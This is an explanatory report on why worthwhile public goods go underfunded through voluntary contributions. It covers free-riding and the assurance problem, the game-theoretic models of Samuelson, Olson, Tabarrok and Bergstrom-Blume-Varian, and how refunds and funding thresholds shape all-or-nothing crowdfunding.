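# Voluntary contributions to public goods: why worthwhile projects go unfunded, and what this means for crowdfunding

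## The contribution game and its two problems

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. Examples include street lighting, flood defences, clean air and published scientific ideas. Governments pay for many public goods out of taxes. Others depend on voluntary contributions, such as a playground funded by neighbours, a lobbyist in the capital funded by farmers, or a radio station funded by its listeners. Such projects often raise too little even when the people who would benefit value them at more than they cost. Economists have studied the reasons since the 1950s, and the rules of crowdfunding websites such as Kickstarter now include one of the remedies they studied.

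A public good is both non-rivalrous and non-excludable. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's consumption leaves as much for everyone else. A grain of rice is gone once Bob eats it, but Sally can enjoy a Bruckner symphony without leaving any less of it for him. A good is non-excludable if nobody can keep non-payers from using it. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives these examples and adds that whether a good is excludable can change with technology and law. Radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology has made it possible to exclude people. A film in a cinema is also more or less non-rivalrous, but it avoids the trouble public goods face because the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket.

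### Dominant strategies and equilibria

Game theory describes a situation by who takes part, what each person can do, and what each gets (the payoff) from every combination of choices. In a simultaneous contribution game, each person decides how much to give without knowing what the others give, and the total determines what the group gets. A person who gives *g* when the total is *G* gets a payoff of *v*(*G*) − *g*, where *v*(*G*) is what the resulting good is worth to that person.

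A radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally, so its net value, the sum of what it is worth to everyone minus its cost, is 50. Each can only say yes or no to funding it. If both say yes, they split the cost and each ends up with 100 − 75 = 25. If only one says yes, that person pays the full cost and ends up with −50, while the other gets 100. If both say no, both get 0. Bob does better by saying no whatever Sally does: he gets 100 instead of 25 if she says yes, and 0 instead of −50 if she says no. Saying no is therefore his dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do. The same is true for Sally, so they face a prisoner's dilemma: both say no and forgo a station that would have left each of them 25 better off.

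A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. In the game just described, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to say no. But a game can have several equilibria, and it can have them even when no one has a dominant strategy. Suppose the station's cost and its value to Bob and Sally stay the same, but each can now put either 75 or nothing in a jar. The station goes on air only if the jar holds 150, and no money is refunded. If Sally puts in 75, Bob gains by matching it, since he gets 25 instead of 0. If she puts in nothing, he would lose his 75 by contributing, so he should keep it. Neither of them now has a dominant strategy, and there are two equilibria, one in which both pay and one in which neither does.

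### Two reasons for pessimism

For most of the time since 1954, economists have started from the gloomier of these two games. That year Paul Samuelson published "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", a short paper that he later described as a mathematical exposition of ideas from Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. His best-known claim is that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" by pretending to care less about a shared good than they do. The economist Alexander Tabarrok quotes the passage in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, a post about his proposed remedy, in which, if a campaign fails, the people who pledged are paid.

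Suppose the town asks Bob and Sally what the radio station is worth to them, builds it if their answers total at least 150, and divides the bill in proportion to the answers. If both truthfully say 100, each pays 75. If Bob says 60 while Sally says 100, the total is 160, so the station is still built and Bob pays only 56.25. If both say 60, the total is 120 and the station isn't built. Bob can gain by understating because he hears the same broadcasts for less money, whereas a shopper who understates a taste for rice gets less rice. Samuelson concluded that no decentralised system of prices could determine the right amount of a public good.

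*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) extended the argument from government spending to associations of every kind. The economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it as one person acts on a private interest, although social scientists had commonly assumed they would. A union's higher wage or a farm lobby's tariff goes to everyone in the trade, so it is a public good for that trade, and one member's dues make no noticeable difference to whether the trade gets it. Unless the group is quite small, or members are coerced or given some separate inducement to take part, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Olson used the state to test whether loyalty could change this. States can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and they provide the law and order on which all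 other business depends, yet no major state in modern history has been able to support itself through voluntary contributions.

Group size matters in this argument because the larger the group, the smaller each member's return from acting alone. In his later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson wrote that each member of a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of what he does for the group, while each member of a group of a million gets a millionth. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $50,000 and is worth $1 million to an industry. If the industry consists of ten equal firms, any one of them would gladly pay for the whole campaign, since its share of the benefit is $100,000, but if there are a million equal firms, each firm's share is only $1.

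Olson also considered the objection that a member might keep paying for fear that, if he left, others would follow and the organisation would collapse. He answered that in a large organisation nobody notices one lost subscription, so nobody changes plans because of it. This argument is persuasive where slightly less money means slightly less work. It is weaker where a project needs a fixed sum, because a single contribution can decide whether the project is funded if the total is otherwise just short.

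The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The label overstates his claim, because Olson exempted small groups and groups with "selective incentives", which reward or punish people according to whether they did their share. His most obvious example is the closed shop, which makes union membership a condition of employment.

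Olson also wrote in his dictionary entry that a farmer has no reason to pay dues to an organisation that campaigns for a tariff, because he would benefit from the tariff anyway and his dues would almost certainly not determine whether it passed. The dues could fail to matter either because the tariff would pass without them or because it would fail even with them, a distinction that Olson did not develop.

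### The dike

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) distinguished these two cases with a simple story, crediting the underlying idea to Amartya Sen (1967) and David Schmidtz (1991). He assumed that everyone knows the sensible size for the project, setting aside Samuelson's question of how to discover what people want.

Suppose a river is flooding the plain where a town stands. A dike six feet high will certainly hold the river back, but water will run over anything lower and the work will be wasted. Each townsperson either helps build the dike or stays at home. In the table, the first number in each pair is one townsperson's payoff and the second is the payoff to the others.

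| | Others stay at home | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay at home** | 0, 0 | 950, 800 |
| **Help** | −100, 0 | 900, 900 |

Staying at home is a dominant strategy, since 0 beats −100 and 950 beats 900. Everyone therefore stays at home and the plain floods. This is Bob and Sally's prisoner's dilemma again, but the reason for staying at home depends on what the others do. When the others help, the dike will stand in any case, and a person who stays at home saves 50. This is free-riding, which means giving less than the good is worth to oneself because others' gifts will provide it anyway. When the others stay at home, a townsperson has nobody to free-ride on and stays at home to avoid losing 100 on a dike that will not hold. This is the assurance problem, in which people do not give because they expect too few others to give, so that their own gift would be wasted or pointless.

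Someone who is unsure whether the neighbours will help has both reasons to stay at home. If *p* is the probability that the others help, staying at home is worth 50*p* + 100(1 − *p*) more than helping. At even odds that difference is 75, of which 25 comes from free-riding and 50 from avoiding the risk of wasted work. Tabarrok chose the payoffs for illustration, so the proportions have no wider significance. In practice, an outsider who sees an empty riverbank cannot tell which reason kept people at home.

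The assurance problem can stop a project even when nobody would free-ride, as Tabarrok showed with a thought experiment. In it, nobody in the town would knowingly free-ride, but nobody knows this about the others. Anyone who expects the neighbours to help will help too. Anyone who expects them to stay at home will also stay at home, because even the most scrupulous person has no reason to shovel earth for a project that will fail. In terms of the table, scruples reduce the 950 to something below 900, say 850, and leave the other column unchanged. Helping is then the best reply to help, and staying at home is still the best reply to staying at home. The game now has the same two equilibria as Bob and Sally's jar, and in one of them the town floods.

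### What the mayor can do

Now suppose the mayor asks everyone willing to help to come to the town hall, and announces that work will begin only if enough people come to raise the dike to six feet in time. This changes only one of the townsperson's payoffs, from −100 to 0, because volunteers go home without doing any work if too few people come. The mayor could go further and announce that work will begin only if every person in town signs up. The next table gives the townsperson's own payoffs under each rule.

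| Rule | Choice | Others do not sign up | Others sign up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts if enough people sign up | Stay at home | 0 | 950 |
| | Sign up | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs up | Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| | Sign up | 0 | 900 |

The call for enough volunteers gives scrupulous townspeople good reason to sign up, since doing so cannot hurt them and leaves them better off whenever the others come. Self-interested people still get more by staying away, 950 rather than 900. Tabarrok allowed that altruism or fear of the neighbours' disapproval might bring them to the hall, but he wondered whether it was naive to count on that and concluded that, on these payoffs, the rational choice is still to free-ride.

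That conclusion depends on the table having only two columns, one where the others manage without the townsperson and one where they fall too far short for one more worker to help. If the hall is instead exactly one worker short, the next person to sign up is pivotal, meaning that their contribution decides whether the project reaches its minimum. Signing up then yields 900 and staying away yields 0, so even a selfish person signs up. How much free-riding remains under this rule therefore depends on how likely people think they are to be pivotal, and in a large town they may reasonably think it very unlikely.

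Requiring everyone to sign makes each person pivotal whenever all the others have signed. Someone who stays at home no longer gets the 950, because the dike isn't built without them. Everyone signing is now a Nash equilibrium, even if people are purely selfish. But so is any outcome in which at least two people refuse, including the one where nobody signs, because no one can get the dike built by changing only their own decision. Tabarrok regarded the equilibrium in which everyone signs as weak. A single refusal or mistake stops the dike from being built, and the town floods. If each of 99 neighbours independently signs with a probability of 95 percent, the chance that all of them sign is about 0.6 percent.

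Such doubts also tend to be self-fulfilling. If signing up takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a person who expects someone else to refuse will stay home, and their own signature will then be missing. The mayor faces an awkward choice between requiring every signature, which makes the project depend on the town's least reliable member, and requiring fewer, which allows free-riding again.

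### From the town hall to crowdfunding

All-or-nothing crowdfunding works like the call for enough volunteers, with money in place of labour. A project goes ahead only if it raises a set total, called the threshold or provision point. If it falls short, contributors get their money back under a refund rule, or money-back guarantee. The dike had a threshold from the start, since five feet of earth was worth nothing, and the mayor added the refund. A threshold combined with a refund is an assurance contract. Tabarrok names E. R. Brubaker (1975) as an early advocate of using such contracts to pay for public goods.

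On Kickstarter, a creator sets a funding goal and a deadline no more than 60 days away, and the company collects pledges only if the campaign reaches the goal in time. Kickstarter justifies the rule partly by saying that backers pay only if the campaign is viable and creators know they have enough money to deliver what they promised. In other campaigns, called "keep-it-all", the creator collects the pledges even if the total misses the goal, which brings back the −100 payoff in the table. *All-or-Nothing vs Keep-It-All* (2016) argues that keep-it-all lowers what backers are willing to pay, because they face a greater risk that the project will never appear, although partial funding gives the creator some cash and evidence of demand.

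A campaign differs from the mayor's meeting in several ways. Backers choose how much to pledge, and they can watch the total grow. Many also receive a reward, such as a copy of the game they helped finance, so part of their pledge is an ordinary private purchase. Pledges can also exceed the goal. As Kickstarter's *Can projects raise more than their goal?* explains, a campaign stays open until its deadline and the creator receives the surplus, less fees. Someone who pledges after the goal has been met is in the same position as a resident in the column where the dike will be built anyway.

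In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok wrote that the crowdfunding contract solves the assurance problem, because donors need not fear that their money will be wasted, but does not fully solve free-riding. The first claim is slightly overstated. A refund protects donors from losing money on a failed campaign, but it does not stop them from expecting the campaign to fail. Someone who thinks a campaign is doomed expects to gain nothing by pledging, so even the small effort of finding a credit card can seem pointless.

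Economists call any rule under which each person freely chooses how much to give, and the total determines what the group gets, a "voluntary contribution mechanism". This report uses the term in that broad sense, which includes the dike and the crowdfunding campaign, but experimenters often use it for one particular laboratory game that has no threshold. In a typical version of that game, four players each hold some tokens, and every token a player puts into a common account pays 0.4 to each of the four. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, although the group earns most if everyone gives everything. Economists call this game linear because each token adds the same amount however many are already in the account. This also means that a contribution is never wasted because others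 gave too little, so the linear game has a free-riding problem but no assurance problem.

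## Theory: goods that can be supplied in any amount

Most public goods, unlike the common account in the linear game, are worth less at the margin as they grow. The first few shelves of books in a village library matter a great deal to its readers, and the fortieth matters much less. People then have a selfish reason to give something, and the question is how much they will give.

Suppose ten neighbours stock such a library through voluntary gifts. Each neighbour's payoff is *x* + *b* ln *G*, where *x* is the money that neighbour keeps, *G* is the total given, ln is the natural logarithm and *b* measures how much the neighbour cares about books. Money is measured in hundreds of dollars, and *b* is 5 for everyone. The slope of ln *G* is 1/*G*, so one more dollar in the fund is worth *b*/*G* dollars to each neighbour.

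When the fund holds $200, an extra dollar is worth $2.50 to each neighbour, so any one of them would contribute it alone. When the fund holds $500, an extra dollar is worth exactly $1 to each, and giving stops. The equilibrium total is therefore *G* = *b* = 5, in hundreds of dollars, and it would be the same if a hundred neighbours used the library.

But ten people can read each book. At a total of 5, the last dollar brings $1 of benefit to each neighbour and $10 to the group, so the group gains from further spending until 10 × *b*/*G* falls to 1. With *n* people, the best total for the group is *G* = *nb*, which here is 50, or $5,000. If the neighbours split that cost equally, each would pay $500 instead of $50 and still end up about $700 better off. But they could not keep to this arrangement voluntarily, because a neighbour who withdrew would save $500 and lose only about $53 of benefit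 when the library shrank by a tenth.

### Why individual choice misses the efficient amount

In general, a public good is at its efficient level when the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, after Samuelson's 1954 paper. For a private good such as rice, each buyer's own marginal benefit only has to equal the price, because nobody else benefits from the rice Bob eats.

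Voluntary giving falls short because each giver pays the full price of what they add, just as a shopper does for rice. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, explain this by considering a giver who takes money back. At the efficient size, several people's benefits from the last dollar spent add up to a dollar, so each person's own benefit is less than a dollar. Anyone who cuts a gift by $1, and so reduces the good by $1 worth, therefore comes out ahead. In the library example, that person saves a dollar and loses 10 cents' worth of benefit. The temptation to cut would disappear only if a small cut in one gift caused a much larger drop in what the group gets, which is how a funding threshold can help.

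Differences in taste make contributions more unequal. Suppose one neighbour, Ann, has *b* = 8 and the other nine still have *b* = 5. The others would stop at a total of 5, but another dollar is then worth $1.60 to Ann, so she keeps giving until the total reaches 8. At that point an extra dollar is worth only 63 cents to each of the others, so they give nothing and Ann pays for the entire library. The same would happen if her *b* were 5.01, provided she could afford it. If she had only 3 to spend, the others would add 2 and stop at 5. The efficient total is the sum of all the *b*'s, which is 53 when Ann's is 8, however much she can afford to give.

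### The model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian

The logarithmic example leaves out income. A neighbour with *b* = 5, rich or poor, wants the fund to reach 5 and spends any extra income on other things. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out a more general model, which economists now treat as standard. Each person divides an income *w* between private spending *x* and a gift *g*, which cannot be negative. Each person's utility, *u*(*x*, *G*), depends on their private spending and on the total given, *G*, and each treats the others' gifts as fixed. A collector spends all the gifts on the public good.

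Someone with an income of $1,000 whose neighbours have given $200 is, in effect, dividing $1,200 between private spending and the public good. The only restriction is that the neighbours' $200 must go to the public good.

Prajapati (2025), in *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory*, works through an example with time in place of money. Two roommates each have ten hours a week to divide between reading, which is private, and cleaning their shared room. Each roommate's utility is *G*^(1/3) × *x*^(2/3), where *G* is the total hours of cleaning and *x* is that roommate's own hours of reading. A roommate who cleans at all does best by reading for twice as many hours as the two of them clean in total. In equilibrium, each cleans for two hours and reads for eight, so the room gets four hours of cleaning. The efficient total is 6.67 hours.

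With *n* roommates, each cleans for 10/(2*n* + 1) hours. Ten roommates would clean for just under half an hour each, or 4.8 hours in all, when about 33 hours would be efficient. Unlike extra neighbours in the library example, extra roommates do add a little cleaning, but the efficient amount rises much faster, so the gap widens.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that if both goods are normal, meaning that people want more of each when they have more to spend, the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium, with one total and one set of givers. Suppose there were two equilibria, one with a higher total than the other. Anyone who gives in the high equilibrium is choosing as a richer person would, so they must also spend more privately than in the low one. Their income is the same in both, so their gift must be smaller. People who give nothing in the high equilibrium cannot be giving more than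 in the low one. Nobody gives more, so the total cannot be higher. *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (1992), by the same three economists, contains an improved proof.

There can be more than one equilibrium if the public good is inferior, meaning that people want less of it as they grow richer. A bus route might be inferior if people with more money prefer to buy cars. In that case, when one resident gives an extra dollar, another cuts their own contribution by more than a dollar. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) illustrates a case with two people and three equilibria. For most causes that depend on donations, it seems more natural to assume that people want more of the good as they grow richer.

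### Moving income between givers

In 1983 the economist Peter Warr found that small transfers of income among people who all contribute to a public good don't change the total they give. Economists call this result neutrality, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended it.

Suppose Bob and Sally each have $1,000 and the same tastes as the roommates, so that each giver spends $2 privately for every dollar in a shared fund. Each gives $200 and keeps $800, and the fund holds $400. If $150 is then moved from Bob to Sally, Bob cuts his gift to $50 and Sally raises hers to $350. The fund still holds $400, and each still keeps $800. Bob has lost $150 of income, but Sally's gift has risen by $150, so his income plus her gift is still $1,200 and he has no reason to want a different result. The same is true of Sally, whose income has risen by $150 while Bob's gift has fallen by $150.

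Givers with identical tastes end up with the same private consumption whatever their incomes. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) also lists this among the results that were startling when they first appeared. In the example, Bob now has $850 and Sally has $1,150, yet they are equally well off. If someone gave either of them another $100, the fund would rise to $420 and both would keep $840, so Bob should not care which of them received it.

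*Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a literature review by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), sets out the limits of neutrality. The transfer must involve only people who give, and the same people must still give afterwards. In practice, this means that nobody can lose more than their original gift. If Bob loses $300 to Sally instead of $150, he stops giving. Sally, who now has $1,300, gives about $433 by herself, and the fund is larger than it was when incomes were equal. Conversely, a transfer that equalises incomes can reduce the supply of a public good.

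Transfers from people who do not give to people who do can even benefit everybody, a result Faias and colleagues credit to Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. Suppose one rich resident with Sally's tastes has $1,200 and gives $400. Ten poorer residents with the same tastes have $600 each and give nothing, because another dollar in the fund is worth only 75 cents to each of them. If each of the ten hands the rich resident $1, the rich resident gives about $3.33 more, which is worth about $2.50 to each of the ten. Any one of them would lose by sending the dollar alone, so the scheme requires the kind of joint action that was already missing.

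### Taxes that replace gifts

Neutrality extends to taxes spent on the public good. Suppose the town taxes Bob and Sally $100 each and puts the $200 in the fund. Each cuts a gift of $200 to $100, so the fund still holds $400. Economists call this complete crowding out. Once the tax takes more than people were giving, they have nothing left to cut. A tax of $300 each would end voluntary giving and raise the fund to $600, closer to the efficient $667. In this model, then, governments can increase the supply of a public good, but the first dollars they tax from existing givers add nothing to it.

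Actual donors and charities behave differently. The economist James Andreoni surveys the estimates, many of them his own, in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (2019). Comparing grants with gifts directly is misleading, because events such as earthquakes lead both governments and donors to give more to the Red Cross. Abigail Payne corrected for this in an early study and found that private gifts to a charity fell by about half the amount of its government grants. Andreoni and Payne later estimated the drop at about 75 percent of the grants for more than 8,000 American charities and close to 100 percent for more than 13,000 Canadian ones.

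The Canadian figure supports the model less than it seems to, because 64 percent of the crowding out came from charities, which did less fundraising once they had a grant. In the American data the share was 70 percent. Canadian donors who gave directly, rather than through events such as gala dinners, gave more after a grant, possibly because they took it as a sign that the charity was good. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith also compared British charities that won large lottery grants with similar applicants that did not, and found that the grants increased the charities' total income, most clearly among smaller charities. These findings do not fit the model, in which Bob and Sally subtract their taxes from their gifts.

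### Large groups and the pleasure of giving

A more serious problem is that the model predicts too few contributors. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988), Andreoni showed that the fraction of people contributing in the model shrinks towards zero as the economy grows.

To see why, suppose everyone has Bob and Sally's tastes and incomes are spread evenly up to $1,000. A giver keeps twice the amount in the fund and gives away the rest, so anyone whose income is less than twice the fund gives nothing. As more people join, the fund grows, and the income needed to give rises with it.

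| People in the group | Total given | Lowest income at which anyone gives | Share who give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about $455 | about $910 | 10% |
| 10,000 | about $495 | about $990 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | just under $500 | about $999 | 0.1% |

The total never passes $500, although the efficient amount is already about $17,000 for the group of 100. There are far more real donors than this. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, note that most households give to charity each year and that average giving in the United States is nearly 2 percent of income. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, also blamed the assumption that people care about their own gifts only for what they add to the total.

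Andreoni responded by changing that assumption. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), he assumed that people also benefit from the act of giving, and called this benefit a "warm glow". Utility becomes *u*(*x*, *G*, *g*), where the person's own gift *g* counts both as part of the total *G* and for its own sake. Gifts from others and taxes are then no longer perfect substitutes for one's own gift.

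In the library example, pleasure in giving can be represented by adding ln *g* to each neighbour's payoff. With *b* = 5 for everyone, each neighbour now gives until 5/*G* + 1/*g* = 1. Ten neighbours give 1.5 each, for a total of 15 instead of 5. With *n* neighbours, each gives 1 + 5/*n*, so even in a very large group everyone gives about 1. A tax of 0.5 a head, enough to eliminate voluntary giving in the original example, reduces gifts here only from 15 to about 13.7. The library is still much too small, since the efficient total is 60 when the neighbours' pleasure in giving is counted as a benefit.

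This success is limited, because universal giving follows from the choice of formula. The term ln *g* makes a gift of zero infinitely unpleasant. Andreoni and Payne acknowledge a more general version of this problem. They describe warm glow as something of a black box, which might contain sympathy, guilt, social approval or the wish to follow a norm. These motives may respond differently to a change in the rules of a fundraising campaign.

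There is, however, direct evidence that people care about more than the total contributed. Andreoni and Payne describe an experiment by Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman in which every dollar a subject gave to a charity reduced the experimenter's donation by a dollar. Subjects who cared only about the charity's income would have kept the money, since giving didn't change that income, but 57 percent of subjects gave.

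How much this matters seems to depend on how well funded the cause already is. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) reports an experiment that paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered a fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum towards books for the child, and only the participant could add to it. Crowding out was essentially complete when the foundation's gift was small, but incomplete when it was large. This fits a mixture of motives. A child with hardly any books needs more of them, whoever pays, but once the child has plenty, the pleasure of giving becomes a larger part of the reason to add another. In a 2014 version of the paper, the researchers concluded that warm glow was weak in their experiment and that concern for the child explained most of the giving. Warm glow probably matters more to donors to a large national charity, whose position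 is very different from that of someone who is a child's only other source of books.

### Disagreement over who pays, and failure to build

The original library example, in which all ten neighbours have *b* = 5 and no warm glow, has many equilibria, all with total gifts of 5. Each neighbour could give 0.5, two could give 2.5 each, or one could give 5 while the other nine give nothing. Any division of 5 is an equilibrium because nobody wants to change their gift at that total. The uniqueness theorem does not apply here because it requires people to want more of the public good when they have more to spend, and these neighbours do not. The warm-glow version has a single equilibrium, in which everyone gives 1.5.

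The library ends up the same size however the neighbours divide the contributions, though they may care a great deal about the division. Pessimism about others does not make the library smaller, because a neighbour who expects the rest to give only 2 will give 3. The model therefore has plenty of free-riding but no assurance problem. Voluntary giving can fall to zero even without pessimism. If the payoff from books were 0.5 × ln(1 + *G*), the first dollar would be worth only 50 cents to each neighbour and nobody would give, although the efficient total would be 4. Giving would be a mistake even for someone who expected the others to be generous.

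The outcome changes if the project has a minimum workable size. Suppose the library building costs 20, so that each neighbour's payoff from the library is 5 ln *G* once the fund reaches 20 and zero below that. At 20 the library is worth about 15 to each neighbour, so nobody will pay for it alone. If all ten give 2, each is about 13 better off than with no library, and nobody wants to withdraw, since a neighbour who did would save 2 but lose the 15. If nobody gives, nobody can gain by starting. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. With the threshold, people who would otherwise have stopped at 5 may raise 20, but they may also raise nothing because each expects the others to give nothing.

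## Theory: projects that need a minimum sum

Three families want a playground that costs 25. It is worth 5 to the Adlers, 10 to the Bakers and 20 to the Coles, so its net value is 10. The numbers come from the economists Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee, who also ran laboratory games of this kind.

Each family makes a pledge without knowing what the others have pledged. If the pledges add up to at least 25, a collector takes the money and builds the playground. If they fall short, every family gets its money back. A family that values the playground at *v* and pledges *g* therefore ends up with *v* − *g* if the total reaches 25, and with 0 if it does not.

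### Many ways to pay for it

Suppose the Adlers pledge 3, the Bakers 7 and the Coles 15. The playground is built, and the families are better off by 2, 3 and 5. If the Coles pledged more, they would pay more for the same playground. If they pledged slightly less, they would get their money back but lose a playground worth 20 to them. The same reasoning applies to the other two families, so this is a funding equilibrium.

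The same is true of every other split that adds up to exactly 25 and charges no family more than the playground is worth to it. The Coles might pay as little as 10 or as much as 20. If the pledges are 4, 2 and 19, the Bakers pay 2 for a playground worth 10 to them. The Coles gain only 1, but they still do best by paying. The threshold therefore limits free-riding to what the other families will accept but does not end it, and the families can still quarrel over how to split the cost even when they all want the playground.

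A total above 25 is never an equilibrium, because any family that has pledged could pledge slightly less and still get the playground. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that this remains true if the collector refunds the surplus, as long as pledging an extra dollar never brings a family more than a dollar back. Real campaigns that exceed their goals must therefore involve something the model leaves out, such as rewards for backers or uncertainty about what others will pledge.

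The rule also means that no equilibrium can fund a project that costs more than it is worth to the group. If the playground cost 40, at least one family would have to pay more than the playground is worth to it, and that family would rather withdraw.

A threshold discourages small cuts only if they would cancel the whole project, and Bagnoli and Lipman showed how easily this condition can fail. In their example, two households are collecting for streetlights. The first light costs $1,000 and is worth $1,000 to each household. A second costs another $1,300 and is worth $700 to each, so both lights are worth building. If the collector builds as many lights as the money allows, there is no equilibrium in which the households pay for both. If they gave $2,300 in total, at least one household would be giving $1,150 or more. That household could cut its gift by $1,000 and lose only the second light,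 which it values at $700.

If the collector refuses to build fewer than two lights, each household can pay $1,150 for lights worth $1,700 to it, and neither has a reason to give less. If an organiser reveals that a smaller version will go ahead on less money, contributors have less incentive to pay for the full one.

### When failure is an equilibrium

If nobody pledges anything, no family can gain by changing only its own pledge. The Coles could build the playground alone, but they would pay 25 for something worth 20 to them. Pledges of (0, 0, 0) are therefore a failure equilibrium, even though all three families would be better off at (3, 7, 15).

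Not every failed collection is an equilibrium. If the pledges are 3, 7 and 12, the total is 22, and the Coles would gladly add the missing 3. For failure to be an equilibrium under a refund, nobody must be able to gain by closing the gap. With *C* for the cost and *G* for the total pledged, this means that

*G* < *C*, and (*G* − *g*) + *v* ≤ *C* for every person.

The expression in brackets is the total that everyone else has pledged. If that total plus a person's valuation does not exceed the cost, that person cannot gain by pledging enough to fund the project.

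With pledges of (0, 0, 14), the collection fails and no family has a reason to change its pledge. The others' pledges plus the family's own valuation come to 14 + 5 = 19 for the Adlers, 14 + 10 = 24 for the Bakers and 0 + 20 = 20 for the Coles, and none of these sums exceeds the required 25. If the Coles pledged 16 instead, the sum for the Bakers would be 26, and they could complete the collection by pledging 9 for a playground worth 10 to them.

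The condition means that the remaining gap must be at least as large as the extra amount any one person would still be willing to pay. In the playground example, this limits how close a failure equilibrium can come to success. Adding up the three families' conditions counts each pledge twice and gives 2*G* + 35 ≤ 75, so the total cannot exceed 20. Pledges of (0, 5, 15) reach that limit.

Crowds are in a much worse position. Suppose a campaign needs $10,000 and would be worth $50 to each of 400 people, or $20,000 in all. Any set of pledges totaling $9,950 or less is a failure equilibrium, because the gap is at least $50 and no one person would gain by closing it. The campaign can therefore fail even when it is 99.5 percent funded.

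All-or-nothing crowdfunding for public projects has this structure, as Chandra, Gujar and Narahari (2016) pointed out in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects*. They noted that a valuable project gets no funding in many of the rule's equilibria, and they attributed this to free-riding. But at (0, 0, 0) nobody is relying on others to provide the playground, so the failure there is the assurance problem.

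### What the refund changes

Now suppose the collector keeps the money whether or not the playground goes ahead. The funding equilibria are the same as before, since nobody at (3, 7, 15) wants to change under either rule. But (0, 0, 14) is no longer an equilibrium, because the Coles would lose their 14 and would do better to give nothing. The same is true of any failed collection in which somebody has given something, so the only equilibrium in which the collection fails is (0, 0, 0).

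A refund therefore adds equilibria in which the project fails, which seems strange for a rule meant to encourage giving. It may still help, and the reason depends on the difference between strict and weak equilibria. An equilibrium is strict if anyone who alone changed their choice would be worse off. It is weak if at least one person could choose differently and end up equally well off.

Without a refund, (0, 0, 0) is a strict equilibrium, because any family that gives something on its own ends up worse off. With a refund, every failure equilibrium is weak. At (0, 0, 0), the Coles could pledge 16 at no cost, since they would get it back. If they did, the Bakers would want to pledge 9, and the playground would go ahead. The equilibrium (3, 7, 15) is strict under both rules. Arguments for ruling out failure equilibria start from this difference between weak and strict equilibria.

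Because pledges are refunded if the project isn't funded, a family can pledge more than the project is worth to it in equilibrium. If all three families valued the playground at 10, for example, then (12, 0, 0) would be an equilibrium. The first family gets its 12 back as long as the others don't pledge enough to fund the playground.

Much of this depends on pledging taking no effort. If it took even a little, like the walk to the town hall, the Coles would not pledge 14 to a failing collection, so (0, 0, 14) would no longer be an equilibrium. But (0, 0, 0) would again be a strict equilibrium, because a family that pledged alone would make that effort for nothing. Its loss would be much smaller than without a refund, when it would lose its whole gift.

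### Giving a fixed amount or nothing

The families could give any amount. When people can only give a fixed amount or nothing, as with a standard membership fee or a day's labour on the dike, the equilibria can be counted. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) is the classic analysis. In its game, each person values the project at more than the contribution, and the project goes ahead if enough people contribute.

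Suppose there are five people and the project needs three contributors. If exactly three contribute, none of them wants to withdraw, because the project would then fail, and neither of the other two wants to contribute, because the project will go ahead anyway. There are 10 ways to choose three of the five people, so there are 10 equilibria in which the project is funded.

Without a refund, the project fails in only one equilibrium, where nobody gives. With a refund, it fails in six, because there is also an equilibrium for each of the five people pledging alone. The lone pledger gets the money back, so has no reason to withdraw, and nobody else can bring the number of pledges to three by joining. Two pledges are not an equilibrium, because any of the remaining three people would gain by becoming the third.

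More generally, if the project needs *k* contributors, a refund makes every outcome with *k* − 2 or fewer pledges a failure equilibrium. For a group of five, the numbers are as follows.

| Contributors needed | Funding equilibria | Failure equilibria, no refund | Failure equilibria, refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 26 |

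The number of failure equilibria grows quickly with the size of the group. If ten people each choose whether to pledge, there are 1,024 possible outcomes. If the project needs all ten pledges, as when the mayor required every signature, and there is a refund, only the outcome in which everyone pledges is a funding equilibrium. The 10 outcomes with a single refusal are not equilibria, and the other 1,013, which have at least two refusals, are all failure equilibria.

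Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that this pattern is general. When each person makes a definite choice, every equilibrium that exists without a refund also exists with a refund, and the refund may create others.

### When nobody knows who will give

When a project needs contributions from three of five strangers, the group has no obvious way to decide which of the 10 possible trios should pay. Game theorists often study such cases by looking for a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone gives with the same probability *p*. This probability can describe each person's uncertainty about whether the others will give, without anyone choosing at random.

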